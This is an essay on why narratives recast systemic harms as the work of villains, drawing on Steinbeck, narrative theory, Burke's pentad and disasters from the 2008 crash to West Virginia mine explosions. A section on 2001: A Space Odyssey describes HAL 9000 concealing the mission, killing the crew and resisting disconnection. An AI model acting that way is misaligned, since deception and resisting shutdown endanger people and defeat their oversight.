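# Why stories turn systemic harms into the work of intentional villains

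## Harm that nobody intended, and the search for someone to blame

When something goes badly wrong for many people at once, people often explain it as the work of someone who wanted it to happen. They are sometimes right, but many serious harms result from incentives, bad design, accumulated small errors, or a failure to cooperate when everyone would gain from it, and people blame villains for those too. Literary theorists, psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have each studied part of this habit.

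In John Steinbeck's 1939 novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, an Oklahoma tenant farmer who is losing his land in the Great Depression looks for someone to blame. A tractor driver has stopped for lunch beside the tenant's house, which he is going to knock down that afternoon. The tenant, who built the house, recognises him as a neighbour's son and promises to shoot him if he comes too close. The driver replies that another man would be on the tractor before the tenant was even hanged. The tenant asks who gave the orders, and the driver says the bank did. The tenant proposes to go after the bank's president and board of directors with his rifle, but the driver has heard that the bank gets orders too, from somewhere in the East, to make the land show a profit or close. "Who can we shoot?" the tenant asks. The driver doesn't know. He says there may be nobody to shoot and the thing may not be men at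 all, and after lunch he drives through the corner of the house.

The tenant is unnamed, and the scene is outside the main plot, in one of the general chapters that Steinbeck placed between the episodes about his central family, the Joads. According to San José State University's *The Grapes of Wrath* guide, these chapters provide the story's social context.

Two details in the chapter complicate the driver's answer. Earlier, the landowners' agents tell the tenants that the bank is a monster, which lives on profits and dies if it stops growing. When the tenants object that a bank is only made of men, the agents reply that every man in a bank hates what the bank does, and the bank does it anyway. This belief is convenient for the agents because it excuses their own part in the evictions. The driver also mentions that where a family is slow to leave, he might get a couple of dollars for having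 an "accident" and caving the house in a little. That money is a bribe, and a person chooses to take it, however large the forces behind the tractor. The tenant is wrong about the rifle, but he sees something that the driver misses. He says that men made this, unlike lightning or an earthquake, so they can change it.

### Harm, villains and monsters

A *systemic harm* is damage that comes from the interaction of many parts, rules or incentives, whether or not some of the people involved are also to blame. An *agentless harm* is a systemic harm that no person, group or machine aimed to cause. The low cotton prices of the 1920s are a fairly clear example, because no farmer wanted them. According to the Oklahoma Historical Society's *Tenant Farming in Oklahoma*, low prices pushed farmers to grow more cotton, and the resulting surplus pushed prices lower still.

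Calling a harm "agentless" means only that nobody intended it. People may still have foreseen it, been careless, or made money from it.

A *villain* is a character whom the teller shows causing harm on purpose. *Personification* means describing something without a mind as if it had aims and made choices, as in "inflation robs savers", "the market punishes a company" or "the bank needs its profits". Personification often creates a villain, but Steinbeck's agents use it to avoid being seen as villains themselves, by blaming the bank, which they call a monster.

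Scholars have long distinguished harm that has a doer from harm that does not. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung's *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969) separated "personal" violence, which somebody commits, from "structural" violence, which is built into the way a society distributes power and resources. Galtung called it personal violence when one husband beats his wife, and structural violence when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance. He counted harm as violence only if people could have avoided it. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century did not count, because medicine could do little about the disease then, but a death from it in 1969 did.

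Galtung also distinguished between whether anyone acted and whether anyone intended the result. A motorist who runs over a child by mistake has acted but did not intend the harm. Ethical systems aimed at intended violence, he thought, will tend to catch smaller harms and miss larger ones. He noticed that violence with a doer fits our idea of drama, and even the structure of a simple sentence (subject, verb, object), while structural violence fits neither. But he called it the opposite fallacy to look only at structures and ignore persons. He avoided the word "exploitation" partly because the verb "exploit" leads people to accuse somebody, often without grounds, of intending the whole arrangement. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady attacked Galtung's account in 2008, and *Structural Violence*, an article written in reply, defends it, though the word "harm" is less disputed.

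### Three ways to get a villain

Sometimes the teller invents the villain. No poisoner caused the plague, but in 1348 and 1349 people in many European towns decided that Jews had spread it by poisoning wells, and murdered thousands of them.

In other cases the villain is a real person who may well have done something wrong, but whom the teller has singled out from many others who also played a part. After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Department of Justice prosecuted two former managers at the investment bank Bear Stearns, alleging that they had misled investors about hedge funds full of mortgage-backed assets. The prosecutors had emails in which the two men disparaged those same investments, but the jury acquitted them. The Fiscal Times' *They Shoulda Known! Financial Crisis was Avoidable* described the outcome as a failure to convince jurors that individuals should take the blame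 for a crisis that few had predicted. Two people can mislead investors by themselves, and that was all the managers were charged with, but by the time of the article they had come to represent the whole crisis.

Sometimes a villain really is responsible. The political scientist Deborah Stone sorted the causes that people give for public problems into four types. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter that summarises her scheme, puts cigarette manufacturers under intentional causes, where a person or group knowingly did harm. "Knowingly" is slightly weaker than "on purpose", since a tobacco company wants to sell cigarettes rather than cause cancer, but most people don't think this excuses the company much.

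The driver's remark about the next man on the tractor suggests a rough way to tell these cases apart, which is to ask whether the harm would still happen without the person. If it would, punishing that person will not repair much. But the test only shows whether someone was replaceable, and people who like systemic explanations are apt to forget that replaceable people can still do wrong. This driver seems ready to take the two dollars, even though any other driver might have been offered them.

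### "Systemic" does not mean that nobody is culpable

The migration from Oklahoma behind Steinbeck's scene had both deliberate and impersonal causes. According to the Oklahoma Historical Society, the vast majority of those who left were tenants whose landlords had evicted them, and a federal farm programme and a changing economy contributed more to the migration than the weather did, though people commonly attribute it to the Dust Bowl drought.

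The programme came from the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid landowners to plant less and so reduce the surplus. Officials meant owners to split the payments with their tenants. This worked fairly well in the first year, when the government paid farmers to plough under part of the crop already in the ground, and tenants took part directly and shared fully in the money. *Agricultural Adjustment Administration and the Decline of Oklahoma Cotton Tenancy*, an Oklahoma State University thesis, reports that new two-year contracts changed this in 1934. Share tenants and sharecroppers, who were most of the cotton tenants, could now take part only through their landlords. Landlords could either share the payments with them or rent land to the government and work their holdings with hired labour, and most chose hired labour.

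In *Labor for the Picking*, Whatley (1983) says that the programme and the depression also encouraged the use of tractors. Together, he argues, they made rights in land more valuable without securing the tenant's share, and they eased the shortage of harvest workers that had been holding machinery back. So the tractor was in the tenant's dooryard partly because of federal policy, which is missing from the driver's chain of command.

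Historians had often blamed the Act for the evictions, but their evidence was rather thin. Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013) tested the link statistically in *New deal or no deal in the Cotton South* and found that the cotton programme played a significant part in displacing black and white sharecroppers and black managing tenants. They also note that landlords who displaced these workers were violating their contracts under the programme.

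The officials were trying to rescue farm prices. The landlords were responding to an incentive that the officials had created, and some also cheated by breaking their contracts. The harm was systemic, but some of the people who contributed to it were culpable. The case also counts against the idea that people always look for a culprit, because in popular memory, bad weather has replaced the human decisions.

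The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash of 2008, faced the same mixture on a larger scale. Much of its 2011 report describes a chain in which nobody intended a collapse. Brokers passed mortgages to lenders, lenders passed them to firms that bundled them into securities, and investors bought the bundles. Each party believed it could hand the risk to the next at a moment's notice. When borrowers stopped paying, the losses turned out to be concentrated in a few very large institutions. The commissioners remarked that too many of the big investment banks, which had borrowed heavily against little capital, had been "thinking alike".

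But the same report also describes people who knew about problems with the loans. Executives at the mortgage lender Countrywide recognised that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences", and they went on lending. Large financial firms checked samples of the loans they were buying, learned that a significant percentage fell below their own standards, and sold the securities anyway without telling investors. The commissioners reached a verdict that is untidy but probably right. They concluded that a crisis of this size could not be the work of a few bad actors, but they also refused to say that everyone was at fault, and they placed special responsibility on regulators, other public leaders and the chief executives of the firms that failed.

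Three Republican members of the panel dissented. One of them, Bill Thomas, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault* that by blaming everybody, the panel had neglected its main duty to identify causes. "When everything is important, nothing is," the three wrote in a dissent that Courthouse News quotes. They wanted fewer causes and some ranking among them, not a culprit. Their own list of ten essential causes includes a credit bubble and a housing bubble. That is a fair demand of any systemic explanation, since a list of everything that went wrong explains very little.

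Philosophers disagree about how often a systemic harm leaves nobody to reproach. Sankaran (2021), in *"Structural Injustice" as an Analytical Tool*, uses the term "structural injustice" for injustices that nobody can attribute to particular actions by bad actors. McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, doubts that there are any pure cases, in which nobody intended or could foresee the injustice and nobody has the power to put it right, though she allows that climate change is a contender. Many harms fail this demanding standard because someone could have prevented them, but they are still agentless in the sense above because nobody was aiming at them. Much of the argument about villains is about this point. Some people think that calling a harm "systemic" excuses the guilty, and others think that any talk of guilt misunderstands systems, but the word implies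 neither.

### Five claims that need separate evidence

The idea that stories turn systemic harms into the work of villains, and that this matters, is really a bundle of claims.

1. Stories need agents. A plot about harm is hard to build unless somebody in it is doing the harm. The evidence here is stories themselves, including the ones that manage without.
2. Minds infer agents. People who meet an event with no obvious author tend to suppose one. Finding out how readily they do so takes experiments.
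3. Intended harm seems worse. People judge the same damage to be larger when someone meant it. A fair test keeps the damage fixed and changes only the intention.
4. Agent-centred stories spread better. Showing this takes records of what people retell and share, and some way of separating the villain from everything else that makes a story catch on.
5. Public attention and money follow. The evidence for this would be news coverage, laws and budgets.

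Writers often infer from the psychology of villain stories that these stories shape government budgets, but the psychology alone doesn't establish this. Even if villains were indispensable to plots, easy to imagine, frightening and highly shareable, a government might still spend its money on whatever its agencies and lobbies press for. Attention to a villain also doesn't always reduce attention to the system, since a scandal about one bank can lead to a reform of banking. The cotton programme is a small counterexample, because in 1933 Congress spent public money on a surplus that no one had intended and that had no villain. One case does not refute a tendency, but it does show that the claim about budgets needs its own evidence.

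For AI, the most pressing claim is the one about attention and money, because the best-known story of AI danger is about a machine that turns on people. Other failures have no villain. One is *drift*, as when a hospital's risk model keeps scoring patients after the mix of patients has changed. Another is *correlated error*, as when several models make the same mistake, so none of them corrects it. If harms with villains do get more attention, failures like these will get less than their damage justifies.

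## Why plots need an opponent

Most modern theories of plot go back to *Morphology of the Folktale*, which the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp published in 1928. Few Western scholars knew the book until an English translation appeared thirty years later. Propp worked through the fairy tales in Alexander Afanasyev's collection and recorded what the characters did, paying little attention to who they were. If a snake carries off a girl in one tale and a witch steals a child in another, Propp counted both as the same event. He called such an event a *function*, meaning a character's act defined by its role in the plot.

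Propp found thirty-one functions, which *Structural-Typological Study of Folktales* (Meletinsky, 1969) lists in order. They include a prohibition, its violation, a trick, a struggle, a victory, a punishment and, finally, a wedding. A tale can leave some of them out, but the rest appear in much the same order. Propp also found only seven roles: the villain, the donor (who gives the hero something magical), the helper, the princess or her father, the dispatcher, the hero and the false hero. Each role has its own "sphere of action", the group of functions that its holder performs.

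In the tales Propp describes, the villain usually arrives just after somebody has broken a prohibition. Parents tell their children to stay indoors, the children go out, and the snake comes. *Antagonist*, Narrative Transformation Lab's page of quotations from writers on story, includes Propp's line that the villain's role is to "disturb the peace of a happy family". Propp called the harmful act "exceptionally important" because it sets the tale in motion. When a girl is taken, for example, somebody has to go and get her back.

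### Tales that begin with a lack

Propp labelled villainy *A* and paired it with *a*, for *lack*, in which someone needs something they don't have. Ivan has no bride, for example, or the tsar wants the firebird. Meletinsky notes that every tale in the scheme opens with one or the other, and the hero sets out in either case. Propp saw that the two are close, because a theft also leaves someone without something. A tale that opens with a lack starts from that same situation, but no theft has caused it.

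This is awkward for anyone who thinks a story can't begin without a villain. Fairy tales have as many wicked stepmothers and child-stealing snakes as any kind of story, and even there the villain is optional at the start. A tale has to begin with something wrong, but nobody has to have caused it. (A villain may still turn up later, since a hero who goes looking for a firebird can meet all sorts of people.)

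Propp also paid little attention to villains' motives. Hendricks (1975), in *The Work and Play Structures of Narrative*, points out that Propp's functions cover only the outward side of events, and that he put motives among the elements that don't determine the plot. Whether the snake takes the girl out of hunger or spite, the hero has the same job to do. So Propp's "villain" is a weaker notion than the everyday one, because it requires a harmful act but not malice.

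Hendricks is otherwise fairly critical of Propp, who never gave clear rules for separating a function from a detail that only links two functions. Propp's evidence also came from one country's fairy tales, which can't show how novels work, let alone news reports. Later scholars had to generalise the scheme.

### The opponent as a part of speech

The linguist A. J. Greimas did this in 1966 by drawing on grammar. *Existentialist Roots of Narrative Actants* (Herman, 2000) traces the idea to another linguist, Lucien Tesnière, who had compared the sentence to a small drama. The verb is the action, and the nouns are *actants*, the beings or things that take part in it, even passively. Greimas applied the term to stories, three years before Galtung's remark about drama and the simple sentence.

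Greimas reduced Propp's seven roles to six actants, arranged in pairs. A *subject* wants an *object*. A *sender* starts the quest and a *receiver* benefits from it. A *helper* assists the subject, and an *opponent* gets in the way. One character can fill several roles or share a role with others.

Herman's three examples of opponents are Claudius in *Hamlet*, the Devil in *The Brothers Karamazov* and Léonce Pontellier in Kate Chopin's *The Awakening*. Claudius and Pontellier play the same role in their plots, but only Claudius, a murderer, is a villain. Pontellier is a conventional businessman who expects his wife to run the house and receive callers, and he obstructs her mostly by being her husband.

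An opponent need not be a person. Greimas applied his model of six roles to a classical-age philosopher's quest to know the world, with mind as the helper and matter as the opponent. He also applied it to Marxism, where the opponent is the bourgeois class. Matter has no intentions, but a class is made of people, so it is easy to talk as if its members had all agreed on a plan.

A storyteller who turns a systemic harm into a villain's work puts the harm, or something connected with it, in the opponent's role. Then the teller or the audience credits whatever fills that role with a mind and bad intentions. Greimas's model accounts only for the role. Monika Fludernik, a literary theorist whose view Herman also describes, is a better guide to the intentions. She holds that readers make sense of stories by using stored expectations about how people behave. On that view, actants are patterns that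 readers use to attribute goals to the participants. If this is right, a reader who finds a bank or a drought in the opponent's role will be inclined to treat it as wanting something. The landowners' agents in Steinbeck's chapter encourage this when they call the bank a monster.

Christopher Vogler, who teaches plotting, makes a related distinction between antagonists and villains. In a passage that Narrative Transformation Lab reproduces, he compares an antagonist and a hero to horses in one team pulling in different directions, and a villain and a hero to trains heading for a collision. Writers may choose a villain simply because that kind of conflict is more exciting.

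### What readers need in order to follow a story

Psychologists tested some of these ideas in the 1970s and 1980s. *Cognitive structures in comprehension and memory of narrative discourse* (Thorndyke, 1977) describes an experiment in which people read a short passage about Circle Island, where farmers who are short of water want to dig a canal. Some read it as an ordinary story. For others, Thorndyke moved the statement of the farmers' goal to the end, cut it, or rewrote the events as loose descriptions in no particular order. The more of the plot he removed, the harder people found the passage to understand and the less they remembered, although the content was largely the same. In another experiment, people read two passages in a row. They remembered the second one better when it repeated the structure of the first with new content, and worse when it repeated the content in a new structure.

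The Circle Island story, a paragraph written for a memory experiment, has no villain. The islanders vote for a canal, the senate decides that it would be bad for the environment, and the two sides end up with a canal so small that no water flows into it. The islanders abandon the project, and the farmers are furious. The story comes close to depicting a systemic harm, and readers coped with it well once they knew what the farmers wanted.

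In *Causal Thinking and the Representation of Narrative Events* (1985), Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek broke stories into single events and linked two events if the later one would not have happened, in the circumstances of the story, without the earlier one. They then compared this causal map of each story with data on what readers had recalled, put into summaries and judged important. Events with many links did better on all three measures, and so did events on the main chain from the opening to the outcome. Readers tended to forget events that led to nothing further. Goals tend to have many links because one goal can lead to many later actions.

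Obstacles are memorable too. Bower and colleagues (1979) found that people remembered a departure from a routine better than the routine itself if the departure affected somebody's goal, as when a diner can't read the menu.

None of these experiments compared a malicious obstacle with an innocent one. They are good evidence that readers want a character with a goal and an obstacle, but no evidence that the obstacle has to be wicked. The work on causal links does suggest a difficulty for stories about systems, though. If ten thousand people each contribute a little to a disaster, each contribution has perhaps one weak link to the outcome, and readers forget events like that. A single culprit linked to everything would be much easier to remember. Trabasso and van den Broek did not test this, since their stories were short and had few characters, but it follows naturally from what they found.

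### Standard stories

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly studied strikes, revolutions and the growth of states for much of his career, and he came to think that ordinary storytelling was a poor tool for explaining them. ArtsJournal quotes his mock recipe for what he called a *standard story*. The storyteller takes a small number of characters, either individuals or groups, and treats them as independent and conscious. Everything important they do comes from their own deliberations or impulses. The storyteller limits the time and place, gives the characters motives and resources, and follows the effects of their actions to some interesting outcome. Better still, the storyteller starts from the outcome and works backwards.

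Tilly objected that most significant social processes depend on at least some causes that are "indirect, incremental, interactive, unintended, collective", or that work through the nonhuman environment. The recipe leaves these out because it traces every effect to somebody's decision. Tilly made a similar complaint in a later book, *Why?* (2006). AcaWiki's summary of the book also lists mistakes, feedback and simultaneous causes among the things that stories almost always exclude.

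A standard story about the Oklahoma evictions, for example, can easily include a landlord who cheats his tenant, or the driver and his two dollars, because each man has a motive and does something. The cotton surplus and the wording of a federal contract are much harder to include. They belong to what the critic Kenneth Burke called the "scene" of an action, as opposed to its "agent".

If no person is available to play the villain, the storyteller can use something else. In the opening of *Why?*, reprinted on Barnes & Noble's page for the book, Tilly remarks that the doer in people's reasons can be "God, evil spirits, Islam, communism, or just plain Them". The story still works with "Them" as a character, and because "Them" refers to no one in particular, there is no one to deny the accusation.

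Tilly once called narrative "the friend of communication, the enemy of explanation". *Tilly on moving through history*, a blog post, applies the line to the 1965 civil rights march from Selma, Alabama. According to the post, an account of who decided what on the day would seriously misrepresent the march because it would leave out fifty years of race, economics and politics. That seems right, but organisers did plan the march, and an account of those fifty years that omitted their role would be at least as odd.

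Tilly objected to one kind of story, the kind most people use, but not to stories in general. According to *Charles Tilly* (Castañeda, 2009), he thought that good narratives were the best way to present scientific findings, and he preferred what he called "superior stories", accompanied by charts and diagrams, to purely technical explanation.

### Whether anyone can narrate an emergent process

The literary theorist H. Porter Abbott went further in 2008, arguing that nobody can tell an *emergent process* as a story without distorting it. An emergent process is a pattern that arises from many local interactions and that no part directs. Examples include traffic jams, ant trails, flocks of birds and stock market movements.

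Raipola's main example in *Unnarratable Matter* is the evolution of dolphins. *Ambulocetus*, which lived about fifty million years ago, could both walk and swim. A writer can easily tell the life of one *Ambulocetus*, who is born, goes hungry, escapes from predators, mates and dies. A writer can also tell the story of the whole line, in which *Ambulocetus* evolves into *Kutchicetus* and then, through several more species, into dolphins. But "evolves into" sounds like an action, and no animal ever performed it. Millions of lives produced the change, with a good deal of chance in each, and no single life had a leading part. Abbott claims that no narrative thread connects the stories of individual animals to the story of the whole line.

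Abbott thought people fill the gap with a "narrative of centralized control", in which some entity directs the crowd. People once supposed that a flock of birds had a leader, and some still suppose that evolution has a designer. He attributed this partly to a fear of losing one's mental grip on events, and thought stress made that fear worse.

Scientists make this mistake too. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems* gives the example of a slime mould whose cells live separately but gather into a single body when starvation threatens. Biologists assumed that a special "pacemaker" cell directed the gathering. Evelyn Fox Keller, who studied the mould with Lee Segel in the late 1960s, later recalled that the assumption seemed so natural that her original question "simply disappeared". The idea flourished for years despite convincing evidence against it. This is a better example than evolution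 because religious belief gave nobody a reason to favour the pacemaker. It is only one case, though, and measuring how often people make the mistake requires experiments on how they understand emergent processes.

Abbott's argument has a weakness. As Raipola reports it, Abbott defines emergence partly as a kind of causality that narrative can't readily represent. If so, emergent processes are hard to narrate by definition, and the open question is how many real disasters are emergent in this strict sense. The 2008 crash was not wholly emergent, since a writer can tell much of it by following one mortgage from hand to hand, without a mastermind.

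McAllister's *The Rhetoric of Emergence in Narrative* discusses a 2018 book in which David Herman, the historian of actants, answered Abbott. Herman grants that narrative works best at a human scale but thinks it can still offer "routes of access" to larger processes. He suggests, for example, using the idea of a species more loosely, as a device for moving between the individual animal and longer spans of time, instead of treating a species as a single fixed thing. Allegory and imagined alternatives can help in the same way.

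McAllister concedes to Abbott that emergence may well be unnarratable. But people write narratives about it all the time, and he would rather ask what each one is for and how its author handles the difficulty. His best example is Christine Brooke-Rose's novel *Subscript* (1999), which covers more than four billion years in nineteen chapters, from single-celled life to the first farmers. Each chapter centres on a different creature, and species change only in the gaps between chapters, some of which last millions of years.

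This solution is ingenious, but it also seems to support most of what Abbott said, because Brooke-Rose leaves the emergent part of the story blank. Her creatures even hear about their ancestors from a "code" that is clearly DNA and talks rather like a narrator. But the code doesn't direct evolution, and the novel has no designer. So Abbott is probably right that a plot can't show how small events add up to a large pattern, but wrong if he means that a storyteller must invent somebody in charge. A writer can leave that gap in the plot and use a graph or a simulation to show how the pattern emerges.

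### HAL 9000

McAllister's other example is Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A black monolith appears among early hominids, and soon one of them picks up a bone and discovers weapons. McAllister compares this to stories of intelligent design, since one object stands in for the untidy process of becoming human. The film's better-known antagonist is HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter.

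HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be working. The two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, talk privately about disconnecting the computer, and HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole and the three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman gets in by another route and shuts HAL down. A recorded briefing then starts to play, and Bowman learns the true purpose of the mission, which HAL had known all along but he and Poole had not.

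Clarke explained HAL's behavior in the novel he published alongside the film, and more fully in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's designers had built it to process information without distorting or concealing any. Officials then ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the men it worked with every day. HAL couldn't obey both instructions, began to make errors, and took the threat of disconnection as a threat to its life and to the mission. The two accounts fill Greimas's roles differently.

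| Role | The film's plot | Clarke's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Bowman | The crew and HAL together |
| Object | Survival | A completed mission |
| Sender | The officials behind the mission | The same officials |
| Receiver | Humanity | Humanity |
| Helper | Poole, and HAL until it turns | HAL's designer, who finds the conflict in the sequel |
| Opponent | HAL | Two orders that HAL could not both obey |

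In Clarke's version, the opponent is an abstraction that comes from the people who sent the ship, none of whom wanted the astronauts dead. The deaths still have an agent, because HAL kills the crew deliberately in both versions, but in Clarke's the trouble starts with those people rather than with HAL.

Kubrick understandably made HAL the opponent, because HAL can lock Bowman out of the spaceship and argue with him, and two incompatible orders can't. Kubrick also kept the secret until HAL was already off, so a first-time viewer watches the whole struggle without knowing what might have caused it. Stories don't have to be told this way, though. Clarke explains the conflict in a few paragraphs of the novel, and the plot still works.

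The difference matters most to anyone who wants to prevent the same harm from happening again. Disconnecting HAL saves Bowman, but the next crew would be in the same danger if they flew with a similar computer that had been given the same two orders.

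## Explaining a disaster by the person or by the circumstances

A viewer of *2001* can blame the deaths on HAL or on its orders. The American critic Kenneth Burke thought that people face this sort of choice whenever they explain what somebody did. *A Grammar of Motives* (Burke, 1945) set out a vocabulary for describing it, including the terms "agent" and "scene".

### Burke's five terms

Burke thought a full account of why somebody did something has to cover five things. The *act* is what happened, the *scene* is the situation in which it happened, and the *agent* is whoever did it. The *agency* is the tool or method they used, not the capacity to act, which is what philosophers usually mean by the word. The *purpose* is what they did it for.

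Burke's own example is a stock adventure plot. A villain ties up the hero and locks him in a room, and the hero breaks his bonds and escapes with the help of a friend and a file. The same events can be explained in several ways. A teller who credits the hero's love of freedom is explaining the act by the agent. Crediting the room is just as reasonable, since being locked up is very likely to make a person think of escape, and that explains the act by the scene. The teller could also credit the file or the friend. Burke even makes a case for the villain, because without him the hero would have had nothing to escape from.

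Burke called these pairings *ratios*. People use the scene-act ratio when they explain an act by its circumstances, and the act-agent ratio when they explain it by the character of the person who did it. Burke's five terms make ten such pairs, which people use both to explain why something had to happen and to argue for what should happen. A traveller from occupied France described its politicians as "prisoners of the situation", which excuses them. A speaker in America argued that President Roosevelt should have unusual powers because the international situation was unusual.

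Burke also separated *action* from *motion*. Action is a body moving consciously or on purpose. Someone who trips over an obstacle has only moved, but Burke adds that if they decide halfway down to go through with the fall, as a rebuke to whoever left the obstacle there, the fall becomes something of an act. He treated one machine as an agency, but thought that machines in vast numbers become part of the scene and affect the people who work among them. Small decisions can build up in a similar way. Each Oklahoma farmer who planted more cotton in the 1920s was acting, but together they produced a surplus that became part of the circumstances they all faced.

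### Who has to answer for it

Burke noticed that people can use either kind of explanation to hide something. People who blame wars on a warlike instinct can ignore the conditions that led to them, and people who attribute a decision to the situation can avoid questions about whoever made it. He quotes an American newspaper that said the Russian army resisted Hitler because its soldiers were devoted to the Russian soil. This explanation let the editors avoid giving socialism any credit.

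*Risky business* (Sowder, 2013), a master's thesis on two mining disasters, shows that the label given to a disaster can affect who is blamed and what happens next. If a company calls an explosion an "act of God", this implies that nobody at the company is responsible, and the company may not have to change anything. Calling it an "accident" implies a human cause but no intention, so some new safety rules might follow. Calling it "sabotage" implies that somebody planned it, and the public will expect a punishment.

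People have excused some serious wrongs by pointing to the circumstances. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Burke quotes Justice Hugo Black's reasoning that the power to protect "must be commensurate with the threatened danger". In this explanation, the danger produced the policy, and the officials who chose it hardly matter. A federal commission that reviewed the exclusion four decades later blamed racism, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

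Explaining a harm by the agent can just as easily put the blame on the wrong person. Sowder describes a case in Maine in which a hunter shot and killed Karen Wood 134 feet from her back door. The jury acquitted him. The scholars Tonn and Endress studied the case and concluded that local custom had decided it. People in Maine were supposed to know not to walk in the woods during firearm season, but Wood came from Iowa. The scene therefore excused the hunter, who had fired without identifying his target, and Wood's walk became the act that needed explaining.

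### Kennedy's bridge

On the night of 18 July 1969, Senator Edward Kennedy drove off a bridge on Chappaquiddick Island, Massachusetts, and his passenger, Mary Jo Kopechne, died. Kennedy did not report the accident until the next morning. A week later he pleaded guilty to leaving the scene, and that evening he gave his account on national television in his *Chappaquiddick Address to the People of Massachusetts* (Kennedy, 1969).

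Ling (1970), in *A pentadic analysis of senator Edward Kennedy's address*, argued that the speech made Kennedy the victim of a scene he could not control. Much of the speech supports this reading. Kennedy said that the road was unlit and that the bridge was narrow, lacked guard rails and stood at an angle to the road. He made the car the grammatical subject of his sentence about the crash, saying it "went off a narrow bridge". He also described nearly drowning and recalled wondering about "some awful curse" on his family.

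According to *A Rhetorical Examination of Motives*, a summary of Ling's article, Ling thought Kennedy used the second half of the speech to make voters responsible for his future. Kennedy complained of innuendo and whispers, then said a senator whom voters distrusted, "with or without justification", should not continue in office. In Ling's view, this made anyone who wanted him to resign seem to believe gossip.

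Kennedy's speech is less one-sided than Ling suggests. He called his failure to go to the police at once "indefensible" and said he did not want to blame the physical and emotional trauma or anyone else, though he mentioned his concussion in the same sentence. He listed the curse among the irrational thoughts he had that night and didn't offer it as a cause. He may have calculated all of this, but he would have admitted less if he had wanted only to look like a victim.

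The reading also depends on what the critic treats as the act. Ling chose the failure to report the accident, while Sowder, retelling Ling's argument, treats the act as driving off the bridge. A dark road and a missing guard rail partly explain the crash, but they don't explain why it went unreported overnight.

Kennedy kept his seat, but polls later showed that close to 90 per cent of people thought the affair had hurt his chances of becoming president. Ling suggested that this was partly because he had blamed the circumstances, and a man whom circumstances can overwhelm doesn't sound like a president. This seems plausible, since politicians and chief executives want credit for being in control when things go well, which makes it hard for them to blame circumstances when things go badly.

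### Two West Virginia mines

Twelve miners died after an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia in January 2006, and another explosion killed twenty-nine at the Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010. The owners of both mines blamed natural causes. International Coal Group, which owned Sago, said lightning had set off methane in a sealed part of the mine. Massey Energy, which owned Upper Big Branch, said a sudden flood of natural gas had come up through the floor.

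The two explanations are nearly the same, but federal investigators accepted the one for Sago and rejected the one for Upper Big Branch. They concluded that lightning was the most likely trigger at Sago, though the blast also destroyed the seals that were supposed to contain it, and regulators later required much stronger ones. At Upper Big Branch, they found that Massey had broken basic safety rules and let coal dust build up, which turned a small ignition into a huge explosion. A jury later convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate safety standards.

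Sowder focuses on a different pair of terms, purpose and agency. In his reading, both companies struggled to reconcile the purpose of coal (jobs, pay and profit) with how they mined it, in a scene that made safety difficult. West Virginians depend on the industry, which supported more than 52,000 jobs in 2011 at about twice the average salary, and have long forgiven it a good deal. After an explosion at Monongah killed about 360 people in 1907, one government official asked how many mules had died. Burke had warned that when purpose dominates an account, the other terms "fall away", so someone who talks only about jobs can lose sight of both the careless manager and the dangerous mine.

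### The Mississippi as a monster

The Mississippi and Missouri rivers flooded for most of the summer of 1993, killing fifty people and causing about $20 billion of damage. On 14 July, CBS devoted much of an episode of *48 Hours* to the flood. In *Media Coverage of Natural Disasters*, McClure went through the broadcast scene by scene.

The presenter, Dan Rather, stood beside a levee in Des Moines and recalled that Mark Twain had called the Mississippi monstrous. "Now the monster is on the loose," he said. The reporter Phil Jones then followed Kim and Scott Camp, a couple in Hardin, Illinois, as they piled sandbags around a house Scott had done up with help from friends and family. Water came up through the sewer anyway, and Scott went to hospital with exhaustion. When Rather asked why the Camps had built on such low land, Jones replied that they were "children of the river", whose parents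 and grandparents had lived there. Rather thanked him and moved on to a story about a heat wave.

McClure thinks the programme could have taken a different direction at this point. In 1879, Congress had set up a commission to build levees along the Mississippi. Later governments kept re-engineering the river while developers built on the floodplains and destroyed wetlands that would have held some of the water. In St. Charles County, Missouri, one of the worst-hit places, poor people lived on the most exposed ground. A viewer of *48 Hours* would have learned none of this and come away thinking the flood was a random act of nature.

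Calling the river a "monster" makes it the villain but still leaves nobody to blame. People can't sue a river or vote it out of office. As with Steinbeck's bank, a story can have a villain without anyone having to answer for the harm.

McClure is a little hard on the programme, which went out while people were still filling sandbags. A long discussion of floodplain policy in the Camps' living room would have been unkind, and could easily have turned into blaming them for where they lived. He has a better case against the rest of the press, which had months to do more. *Newsweek* told its readers that the lesson was never to underestimate nature. *USA Today* did ask whether the levees were worth their cost, and printed a much longer reply from the Army Corps of Engineers, in which a general said that the federal structures had worked as designed. McClure complains that no one challenged this.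 But by the figures he quotes himself, water overtopped or damaged only 40 of 229 federal levees, against 1,043 of 1,347 others, so the general had a point, at least about his own levees. (Environmentalists would answer that flood-control structures can make floods more destructive.)

Politicians do not always escape blame for a disaster without a culprit, either. In *Political Floodwaters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council soon after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the sociologist James Jasper argued that the September 11 attacks had given President George W. Bush a villain to fight, while Katrina had not. He suspected that Katrina would not hurt Bush politically, partly because the blame was so diffuse. But it did lasting damage to Bush's reputation, perhaps because people had no enemy to focus on and focused on the government instead.

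### From reading texts to testing viewers

Jasper's guess illustrates a limit of this kind of analysis. A close reading can show which explanation a speaker chose and, if there are other records to compare, what the speaker left out. It can't show whether the explanation is true, as the two mines show, or how the audience understood it. It is also a poor guide to anyone's real motives. *Dramatism and Rhetoric*, a textbook chapter on Burke, stresses that he was asking what is involved when people *say* why somebody did something.

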